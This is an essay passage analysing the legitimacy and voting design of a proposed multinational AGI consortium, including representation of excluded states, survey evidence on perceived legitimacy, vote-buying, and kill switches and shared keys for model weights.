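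### Compared with what?

Forethought would reply that the realistic alternatives are worse. It argues that governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power, because corporate boards were not designed for that purpose. Control of a private project might end up with the chief executive or the largest shareholders. Forethought also expects the US government to take over a private project eventually, in haste and without partners.

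How well the consortium compares with the alternatives depends partly on whether they would also impose a ban. If an American company built AGI and did not forbid others to do so, Kenya would be affected but not subject to a rule. On the narrower principle, it would have less to complain about than under the consortium, although the world might be more dangerous. If the United States built AGI alone and used export controls to enforce the same limit as the consortium, the consortium would look better, because its governments would answer to more than twice as many people as the US government does.

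A third alternative is the same consortium with votes for outsiders on the limit. Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit is whether some feasible arrangement would do significantly better without excessive transition costs. The consortium can be compared with a US-only project, but also with this more inclusive version, if Washington would accept it.

### Small states and unfree ones

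Giving each outside government one vote would distort representation in a different way. By national population figures, the 93 least populous of the 184 outsiders would hold a majority of the votes with only about 4 per cent of the outsiders' people. An EU voting rule would partly solve this. According to Forethought's survey of voting rules, many decisions in the Council of the EU need at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. If the outsiders used this rule among themselves, small states could not pass anything without large ones. However, India and China have about 39 per cent of the outsiders' population, so together they could block everything. The treaty could prevent this by requiring at least four states to block a decision, as the EU does.

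The objection about unfree states is harder to answer. A dictator's vote may express only his own wishes, and on Buchanan and Keohane's view his consent adds nothing to the consortium's legitimacy. But his people would still live under the limit and suffer from an embargo. Taking away his vote would hardly improve their representation, because they would then have no spokesman at all.

The consortium could give votes only to democratic non-members, but someone would have to decide which governments qualify. V-Dem reclassified India as an electoral autocracy in its 2021 report, a judgement the Indian government rejects. If the founders adopted that label, they would deny a vote to the largest electorate outside the consortium. Goodin's treatment of future generations suggests another approach for people whose governments don't represent them. When people can't vote for themselves, societies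 sometimes appoint guardians who know their interests and have reason to protect them. Exiled lawyers, doctors' associations or independent campaign groups might act as guardians at hearings, though they would have no mandate from the people they spoke for. Giving them a right to be heard seems defensible, but giving them a vote would be much harder to justify.

### Legitimacy from good results

A consortium might also earn its right to rule by doing a good job. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished participation by the people from solving problems for the people. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) traces this distinction through later research. If AGI cured malaria and the consortium shared the cure, few Kenyans might care who had voted.

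Buchanan and Keohane agree that benefits count, and they think the main reason to have global institutions is to provide goods that would otherwise be unavailable. They also set limits, since a body that abused human rights would not be legitimate just because it opened up trade.

A training ban is particularly hard to justify by its results. Outsiders would have to obey it before they had seen any. Its main benefit would be preventing a disaster, and if none happened, it would be hard to tell whether there had ever been a danger. A government asked to accept the ban on these grounds would need to see the safety evidence, so good results are a poor substitute for public justification.

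### Experiments on what people believe

Perceived legitimacy matters in practice because the consortium would need other governments to help enforce the ban, and elected governments will find it harder to help if their voters resent the arrangement.

Dellmuth and colleagues provide some of the best experimental evidence on what changes people's views of international bodies. In late 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. The survey's three rounds covered the UN's work on conflict, the UN's work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A control group rated its confidence in each body from 0 to 10. Six other groups, of around 820 people each, first read a short positive statement, for instance that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. The table gives the average rise in confidence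 over the control group across the three rounds.

| Quality in the statement | Rise in confidence (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decisions | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant, but an equal say had the smallest. Sharing the benefits equally raised confidence more than sharing the decisions did, which could lend some support to Forethought's position. But the difference is only 0.13 points and may well be due to chance.

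The results also varied by subject. For the IMF, every statement except the one about an equal say had a significant effect. For the UN's security work, only the statements about open meetings and domestic democracy did, and for climate change none did. The statement about an equal say had no significant effect for any of the three subjects, perhaps because people don't care much about it, or because splitting the results three ways left groups too small to detect an effect of this size.

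The experiment may understate the effect of exclusion because all four countries belong to the UN and the IMF, so nobody was judging a body that had shut their own country out. Dellmuth and colleagues also note that people respond more strongly to bad news than to good, so telling people their country has no vote might lower a body's legitimacy in their eyes more than telling them countries have an equal say raises it. The sample is another weakness, because the poorest South Africans and Filipinos probably had little chance to take part. People answered online, in English everywhere except Germany, when just over half of South Africans and just over 40 per cent of Filipinos used the internet.

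Other studies have mixed findings. Dellmuth and colleagues report that Tana Johnson found in 2011 that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say, which is a bad sign for a project with a 52 per cent American vote. They also cite a 2013 study in which Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer found that involving civil society made global environmental governance more popular. This suggests that giving outsiders a hearing can help even if they have no vote.

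In *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding*, Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017) tested whether losing national control makes international decision-making seem less legitimate. They asked about 1,600 people in each of Germany and the United States about international climate policy, varying whether countries decided by majority vote and whether decisions took effect at home automatically. On average, neither change significantly affected perceived legitimacy. They found that people understood they were losing control, but judged the arrangements more by how well they seemed to work and how good the procedures were. Both countries would be founders of Forethought's consortium, so this is mild evidence that voters there would tolerate being outvoted, but it isn't evidence of how Kenyans would react to having no vote.

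### What officials and elites think

People who work with international organisations may see them differently. *Who performs better?* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022) uses a survey to compare 49 organisations on how well they solve problems and how legitimate their output seems. According to Forethought's summary, people who worked at these organisations rated regional bodies as more legitimate than global ones. They also gave higher legitimacy ratings to bodies that gave non-state groups access and encouraged deliberation, but they rated bodies that decided by consensus as worse at solving problems.

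The preference for regional bodies suggests that limited membership doesn't ruin a body's reputation with the people inside it. But regional organisations mostly make rules for their own members, so this may not apply to a small consortium whose rules bind outsiders. West African officials might think highly of a West African trade body and still object if nine distant countries regulated their computers.

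*Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, 2021) reports a 2017–19 survey of 860 elites in several countries. Those who were more satisfied with a body's democracy, effectiveness and fairness also tended to see it as more legitimate. This fits the experimental results, but the survey can't show which came first, because an official may call the IMF fair because they already trust it.

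### The experiment that would settle more

None of these studies surveyed people in an excluded country about a body that imposes a ban on their country and punishes violations with a loss of trade. The studies also don't test the central assumption of Forethought's plan, that money can make up for the lack of a vote.

A survey experiment could test this in, say, Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya. Everyone would read about a consortium of nine countries that bans frontier training elsewhere. Each of four groups would then read a different version of what their own country gets: only a dividend, only a vote on the limit, both, or neither. The researchers would ask how much confidence people had in the consortium and, more usefully, whether their government should help enforce its limit.

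The groups would have to be larger than in the 2016 experiment. If answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is a guess, detecting a difference of 0.25 points four times out of five would take about 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 in each country. If the dividend alone raised support for enforcement as much as the vote did, that result would give the founders a practical case for paying outsiders and keeping the votes for themselves, but not the right to do so.

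## Whether a voice for outsiders could restrain the leading state

To restrain the United States, the leading state, outsiders' votes must be able to block decisions it wants. A weaker vote might persuade Kenyans to accept the consortium without changing what the United States does. Forethought's Intelsat-for-AGI plan gives enough figures to work out when outsiders could block a decision.

### The votes needed to stop Washington

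With 52 per cent of the vote, the United States needs other votes only for major decisions, which require a two-thirds majority. If all 100 points of equity carry votes, the founders' combined 67 points are just enough for that majority, so the votes of non-members and later members matter only if a founder dissents.

A smaller founder has 1.9 points on average. If one dissents, the other eight founders have about 65.1 points and need another 1.5, which the United States could probably find. A later member that had bought 2 points could supply them alone. India and China could supply them together, with nearly 2 points between them, if the 10 points reserved for states in good standing carried votes. To block the other founders, the dissenter would have to keep almost every non-founder on its side.

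The reserve is too small to give even a united group of allies enough points to block a decision. If its 10 points and the smaller founders' 15 all went against the United States, they would still need more than 8 points from later members.

Non-voting equity increases the United States' voting power. Companies may buy equity but cannot vote it, and unsold equity presumably carries no vote either. Once 22 percentage points of equity carry no vote, the United States holds 52 of the remaining 78, exactly two-thirds, and can pass major decisions alone.

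| Points that carry votes | US share | What the US needs for a major decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (all) | 52.0% | 14.7 more points, from anyone |
| 90 (all except the reserve) | 57.8% | 8 more points, from anyone |
| 77 (founders and the reserve, before any sales) | 67.5% | Nothing |
| 67 (founders only) | 77.6% | Nothing |

Since 23 points would go on sale in stages, the United States could start out with this power. If points in the reserve carry no votes, as seems likely, the United States would keep it until other countries had bought more than 11 of them. Negotiators could avoid this by requiring two-thirds of all 100 points, whether or not they carry votes. New Zealand's 1.9 points would then be a veto while only the founders were voting. The draft treaty doesn't specify which total to use.

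The main text of Forethought's plan has a better safeguard, because it also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four could block it regardless of their equity. But Forethought left this condition out of its draft treaty. Restoring it would do more to restrain the United States than giving votes to the whole reserve.

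Under any of these rules, the other holders can use their 48 points only to block decisions. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could block any attempt to enforce it against itself.

The treaty could bar a state from voting on its own alleged breach. The other voters would then need 32 of their 48 points to act. The eight smaller founders have only 15, so they would need 17 more, and outsiders' votes might matter a lot. Washington would probably refuse such a clause for that reason.

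### Why a strong state might accept limits

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving it (exit) or by complaining and trying to change it (voice). Complaints tend to carry more weight when the people making them could leave. The Netherlands could leave the consortium and take ASML's chipmaking machines with it. Kenya can't leave because it is already outside, and the training limit applies to it anyway. Its closest equivalent to exit would be to stop helping with enforcement.

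The United States would have the best alternative to staying in the consortium, since half the project's computing power would be on its territory. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, Voeten (2001) used game theory to show that the ability to act alone, or with one ally, helps a superpower get agreements that other states would otherwise veto, though usually not the agreement it likes best.

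Suppose the members can set the strictness of the AI's safety rules anywhere from 0 to 10, the level is now 8, the United States wants 2 and Japan wants 10. If the United States can't leave, Japan vetoes every cut and the level stays at 8.

Now suppose the United States could leave and set its own level at 2, but losing Japanese supplies would be as bad for it as a level three points stricter than it wants. It would accept any level up to 5 rather than leave. Japan would accept any level above 2 to keep it in, so they would settle between 2 and 5. If losing the supplies were as bad as a level six or more points too strict, the United States would have no reason to leave, and Japan could hold the level at 8.

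Japan's veto is therefore worth about as much as the damage Japan could do if the United States left. Giving Kenya a veto too would change very little, because Kenya's refusal would hardly make leaving more damaging for the United States. Kenya's veto could also do harm. Voeten found that when other states are unsure whether the superpower would act alone, it can end up doing so even though everyone would have preferred to avoid it.

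A leading state may also limit itself voluntarily. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001), a study of settlements after major wars, that a dominant state may bind itself to institutions so that weaker states stop fearing it and cooperate willingly. This takes less effort than coercing them and preserves a favourable order after the dominant state's power declines. Intelsat fits his argument quite well, since the United States accepted a 40 per cent cap on its votes after years of expecting its lead in satellites to shrink.

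The argument fits AGI less well if AGI widens the American lead. But before AGI exists, nobody in Washington can be sure that the United States will win the race, or that they will like the president who would control the technology, so limits on everyone could look like reasonable insurance. Forethought lists other attractions for the United States, including shared costs, priority access to scarce chips, and help from foreign researchers who might otherwise hesitate to help one country dominate the rest. These benefits would come mostly from rich allies and chipmaking states, though some of the researchers could come from elsewhere.

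Outsiders could offer approval from governments that don't usually agree with Washington, which allies can't. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that powerful states take coercive policies to international bodies partly because a body with diverse and representative members gives other countries information about the coercer's intentions and the policy's likely consequences, which affects how much support the coercer gets. If nine allies declared that Malaysia had broken the training limit, Indonesia might assume they were protecting their lead. It would be more likely to believe the charge if Brazil and Kenya had voted for it too. The United States might therefore moderate a proposal to win Brazil's and Kenya's votes, provided it still needed other countries to help punish Malaysia.

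Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) argues that international organisations work under two sets of rules. Formal rules give weaker states a fair say in ordinary business, while informal practices let the leading state override those rules when its vital interests are at stake. Weaker states accept this as long as it doesn't happen too often. An American president would probably see many decisions about AGI as vital, so a formal vote for outsiders might work best on the decisions Washington cares about least.

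### Whether outsiders would sell their votes

A government whose vote matters could use it to restrain the United States or trade it for other benefits. *Voting and vetoing* (1996), a game-theory paper, suggests that the government would get little in return. In every equilibrium of the paper's bargaining model, committee members without a veto get none of the gains from the committee's decisions. One intuition is that members with a veto can play the others off against one another. If India asked for too much, the United States could turn to Brazil.

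Real governments seem to have done better than the model predicts. Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries that serve two-year terms without a veto. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the American aid that each developing country received while it was on the Council with what it received in other years, using data from 1946 to 2001 and allowing for changes in the overall level of aid.

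American aid rose by 59 per cent on average when a country joined the UN Security Council, although the increase was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The pattern across years is more persuasive. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many New York Times articles mentioned the Council. Members received no extra aid in the years with the least coverage and nearly 170 per cent more in the years with the most. For a typical developing country, they estimated the gain at $16 million a year, or $45 million in an important year.

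A country campaigning for a seat can't know whether a crisis will occur during its term. Aid also rose around the time a country won its seat and fell back soon after its term ended. If a seat had simply made donors more aware of a country's poverty, some of the increase should have lasted.

The size of the effect is less certain. When Kuziemko and Werker dropped cases in which a country received no American aid, their estimate implied an increase of about 40 per cent in important years. In the same test, members received about 40 per cent less than usual in unimportant years, which vote-buying doesn't obviously explain.

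The study also measured aid, not changes in votes. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money, and governments rarely call a vote they expect to lose. The proposed 2003 resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq, for example, never came to a vote. Some countries may have taken money for votes they would have cast anyway. Others were punished for disagreeing, as Yemen was when it lost American aid after refusing to support the use of force against Iraq in the first Gulf War.

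The World Bank, which hands out money itself, provides similar evidence. Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, found that developing countries with a seat on its board received more than twice as much from its main lending arm, which charges interest. An earlier version (Kaja and Werker 2009) put the average gain at $60 million. They found no significant effect on the Bank's fund for the poorest countries.

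Kaja and Werker credited boardroom culture more than voting power for the money that comes with a board seat. If they are right, even a non-voting seat on the consortium's board might bring Kenya some money. But that money would depend on getting along with the other directors, which is a poor basis for restraining any of them.

The money may not reach the people whose government cast the vote, either. *Trading Favors?* (Berlin, Desai and Olofsgård, 2022) examined where aid went within countries that served on the Security Council, and found more political favouritism in those whose votes were fully aligned with those of the United States. A Kenyan president, for example, could sell the country's vote on AGI and spend the proceeds in the districts that supported him.

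A large dividend might make outsiders harder to bribe. Kenya would have less need of an extra $45 million if it already received $660 million a year, as it would if the project made $1 trillion. But the members decide which states are in good standing, so they could threaten to take the dividend away. A hint that Kenya's status was under review might influence its vote more than any new aid.

### Four designs tested on three events

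Different forms of representation would help in different situations. The table compares four of them in three events: a change that loosens the AI's specification, a finding that Malaysia is no longer in good standing, and an American seizure of the project's data centres. The comparison is based on the assumptions that observers may see documents and speak, that a majority of the non-members' chamber can stop any major decision, and that the parity committee controls only benefits.

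| Design | Looser specification | Finding against Malaysia | US seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers | Can warn the public and undecided founders | Can expose weak evidence | Might notice preparations |
| Voting reserve | Matters only if founders split and other countries have bought enough equity | The same | No effect |
| Chamber with a veto | Can stop it | Can stop it | No effect |
| Parity committee | No effect | Can keep the dividend flowing | Can protect money already set aside |

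The specification is the document that sets out how the AI should behave and whom it should obey. Forethought wants limits on it, such as a rule against making the AI loyal to any one country or person. If the United States proposed that the AI should obey the American president in an emergency, the chamber could block the proposal, while observers could only warn others about it.

However, Forethought counts only the basic constraints on the specification as a major decision. The United States could change the rest with its simple majority, and perhaps use it to rule that a particular change was minor. Unless an independent legal panel decided which changes were major, the chamber might never get to vote.

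A smaller chamber would cost the United States less to buy. If each of the 184 outsiders had a vote, an objection would need 93 votes, so the United States could block it by keeping 92 states from objecting. At $45 million each, that would cost about $4.1 billion. If the outsiders elected 12 delegates instead, winning over six would be enough, at a cost of $270 million. These figures are very rough because Kuziemko and Werker estimated extra aid, not the price of a vote, but either sum would be small for a project making $1 trillion a year.

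A secret ballot would make bribery riskier, because the United States couldn't check whether a government had voted as promised. Citizens couldn't check either, which is a serious drawback in a democracy.

The voting reserve would be the weakest of the designs that include votes. A promise to enlarge it later might not help much, because countries that already hold votes have little reason to hurry. Vestergaard and Wade examined the World Bank's attempts since 2008 to bring votes into line with countries' economic weight, partly through interviews with its staff and directors. They found that China, India and Indonesia were still markedly underrepresented despite repeated commitments.

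The chamber could block the finding against Malaysia, and the parity committee could protect Malaysia's dividend if payments continued by default. Outsiders might therefore deny the United States the consortium's support for a punishment. But neither body could stop the United States from using its own export controls against Malaysia, as it did against its allies over Fable 5.

None of the four designs would do much about a seizure, because the United States wouldn't ask for a vote before sending in troops. The chamber's veto could even make things worse. If the other founders wanted to retaliate and the treaty treated retaliation as a major decision, the United States could block it just by winning over enough outsiders to deny it the chamber's approval. The treaty should let the founders respond to a seizure without anyone's permission.

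### Switches and keys

Forethought's main protection against a seizure is physical. The data centres would have kill switches, and the nine founders would share the key to the encrypted weights, with six of them needed to use it. The United States would therefore need five allies to unlock the weights, while any six of the eight allies could unlock them without American help. Half the project's computers would be outside American territory, so the allies might even continue the project without the United States.

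If it worked, this arrangement would restrain the United States more than any vote in the plan, but it has some practical problems. A data centre needs the weights in usable form to run the model, so American agents might copy them then. Special chips can keep data encrypted until it reaches the processor, but researchers have broken such protections when they had physical access to the machines. Engineers at an American site might also disconnect a kill switch. Bostrom's suggested design, in which data centres stop unless they keep receiving signals from abroad, would be harder to defeat.

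Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. It mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would limit what the United States could seize, but it would leave American-owned chips running.

The consortium could also give parts of the key to a few non-members without giving any one of them control. Suppose Brazil, India and Kenya each received a part, making 12 in total, and unlocking the weights took eight. Any five holders could then keep the weights locked by refusing, so two founders could block an unlocking if all three outsiders joined them, whereas the original plan requires four founders.

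The extra parts would carry some security risk. With an ordinary secret-sharing method, seven parts would reveal nothing about the key. But a thief who had stolen the three outsiders' parts would need only five from the founders, compared with six under the original plan. That seems a fairly small increase in risk, though Washington might disagree. It might also fear that India would refuse to help unlock a model until it got a trade concession.

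### What outsiders could withhold

Without votes or keys, outsiders would have to rely on refusing to provide what the consortium wants. Forethought expects some countries to threaten to withhold chip equipment, ban their citizens from American AI projects or close their markets. It argues that these threats needn't be very credible if the countries ask for little, as they would under Forethought's plan, which leaves the United States in control of most decisions. A veto for 184 outsiders is a much larger request, so the threats behind it would have to be stronger.

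Forming a consortium would itself weaken the outsiders. Forethought points out in its note on world government that other countries could check an AGI project run by one government by threatening war or cutting off semiconductor components. They would be less able to check a coalition, which would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. If the Netherlands and Japan joined, the outsiders would lose the governments best placed to resist Washington. Those governments might restrain Washington from within, but Malaysia couldn't count on them to do so for Malaysia's sake.

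Outsiders could still withhold at least four things.

Before AGI, the outsiders' best bargaining tool is probably their help in enforcing the ban, particularly for countries with data centres or many programmers. But Abungu and colleagues base much of their case for these countries' importance on how AI developers work now, for example by releasing powerful models openly. If developers changed these practices, the countries would lose some of their influence even before AGI arrived.

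The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and Indonesia mines more than half of its nickel. When Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025, prices rose sharply, showing that a single poor country can disrupt a market. But these metals are used mainly in batteries and steel, and data centres need relatively little cobalt or nickel. Gallium, which some chips contain, comes mainly from China. Buyers can also stockpile or look for other suppliers, and the United States is already preparing to license nickel and cobalt mining on the international seabed.

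India could ban the consortium's products or tax them heavily. If the founders were counting on Indian customers to help pay for the next training run, they would have to listen to India. Kenya's market is too small for the same measures to matter much on their own. A ban would also deny Indians the medicines and software that AGI might produce, unless another supplier had something nearly as good. Joining WAICO wouldn't guarantee such a supplier.

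Many researchers in American AI companies come from India and other countries outside the founding group. Those countries' governments could try to stop more researchers from leaving, but couldn't easily recall people who had settled in California and perhaps become American citizens. The researchers would have more influence than the governments, because they could delay the project by refusing as a group to help one country dominate the world.

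Most of this leverage would weaken after AGI. Talent would probably lose its value first, because AGI by definition could do the researchers' work. Forethought thinks it plausible that a project with superintelligence could automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, which would make foreign customers much less important. The project would also no longer need other countries' help to enforce the limit if it could stop rival projects by itself.

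Minerals might keep their value for longer. AI can design a better robot quickly, but someone still has to mine the copper for it. If growth accelerated, demand for metals might rise and mining countries could become more important for a while. This would help Chile and Congo more than Kenya, and the advantage would last only as long as the consortium preferred buying minerals to taking them.

This depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress is slower than Forethought assumes in its argument about world government, or competitors soon catch up, the consortium might need foreign markets, materials and cooperation for decades. Outsiders can't know whether it will, so they would do better to bargain for a veto or a share of the keys before AGI than to rely on withholding cooperation later.

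### Allies who restrain and outsiders who don't count

The allies could restrain the United States without giving Kenya or any other outsider a vote, a seat or even a hearing. Under the six-of-nine rule, Australia, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands could together stop a major decision. Some of them could also withhold chipmaking equipment, and all four could refuse to unlock the weights.

The allies might still fail to use this power. Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection, and Washington could offer them more protection in return for their votes. But Washington would find it harder to buy the votes of eight rich governments with their own data centres than those of poor governments that need loans.

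The other founders would also restrain the United States mainly where their own interests were at stake, so the founders could share power fairly among themselves and still treat outsiders badly. Japan, for example, would have strong reason to oppose an AI loyal to the American president, and its opposition would protect Kenyans as well. It would have much less reason to object if the founders cut Kenya's dividend or lowered the training limit for all non-members.

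Adding outsiders wouldn't necessarily restrain the United States. If all 184 of them got votes from the reserve, the consortium would be more representative, but the United States would be no less powerful as long as the founders agreed. The consortium's lack of representation is therefore a separate fault from its failure to restrain the United States.

If negotiators had time to settle only one clause before AGI, the six-of-nine rule would probably do the most to prevent an American dictatorship. Kenya would benefit too, but would still have no say over its own training limit.
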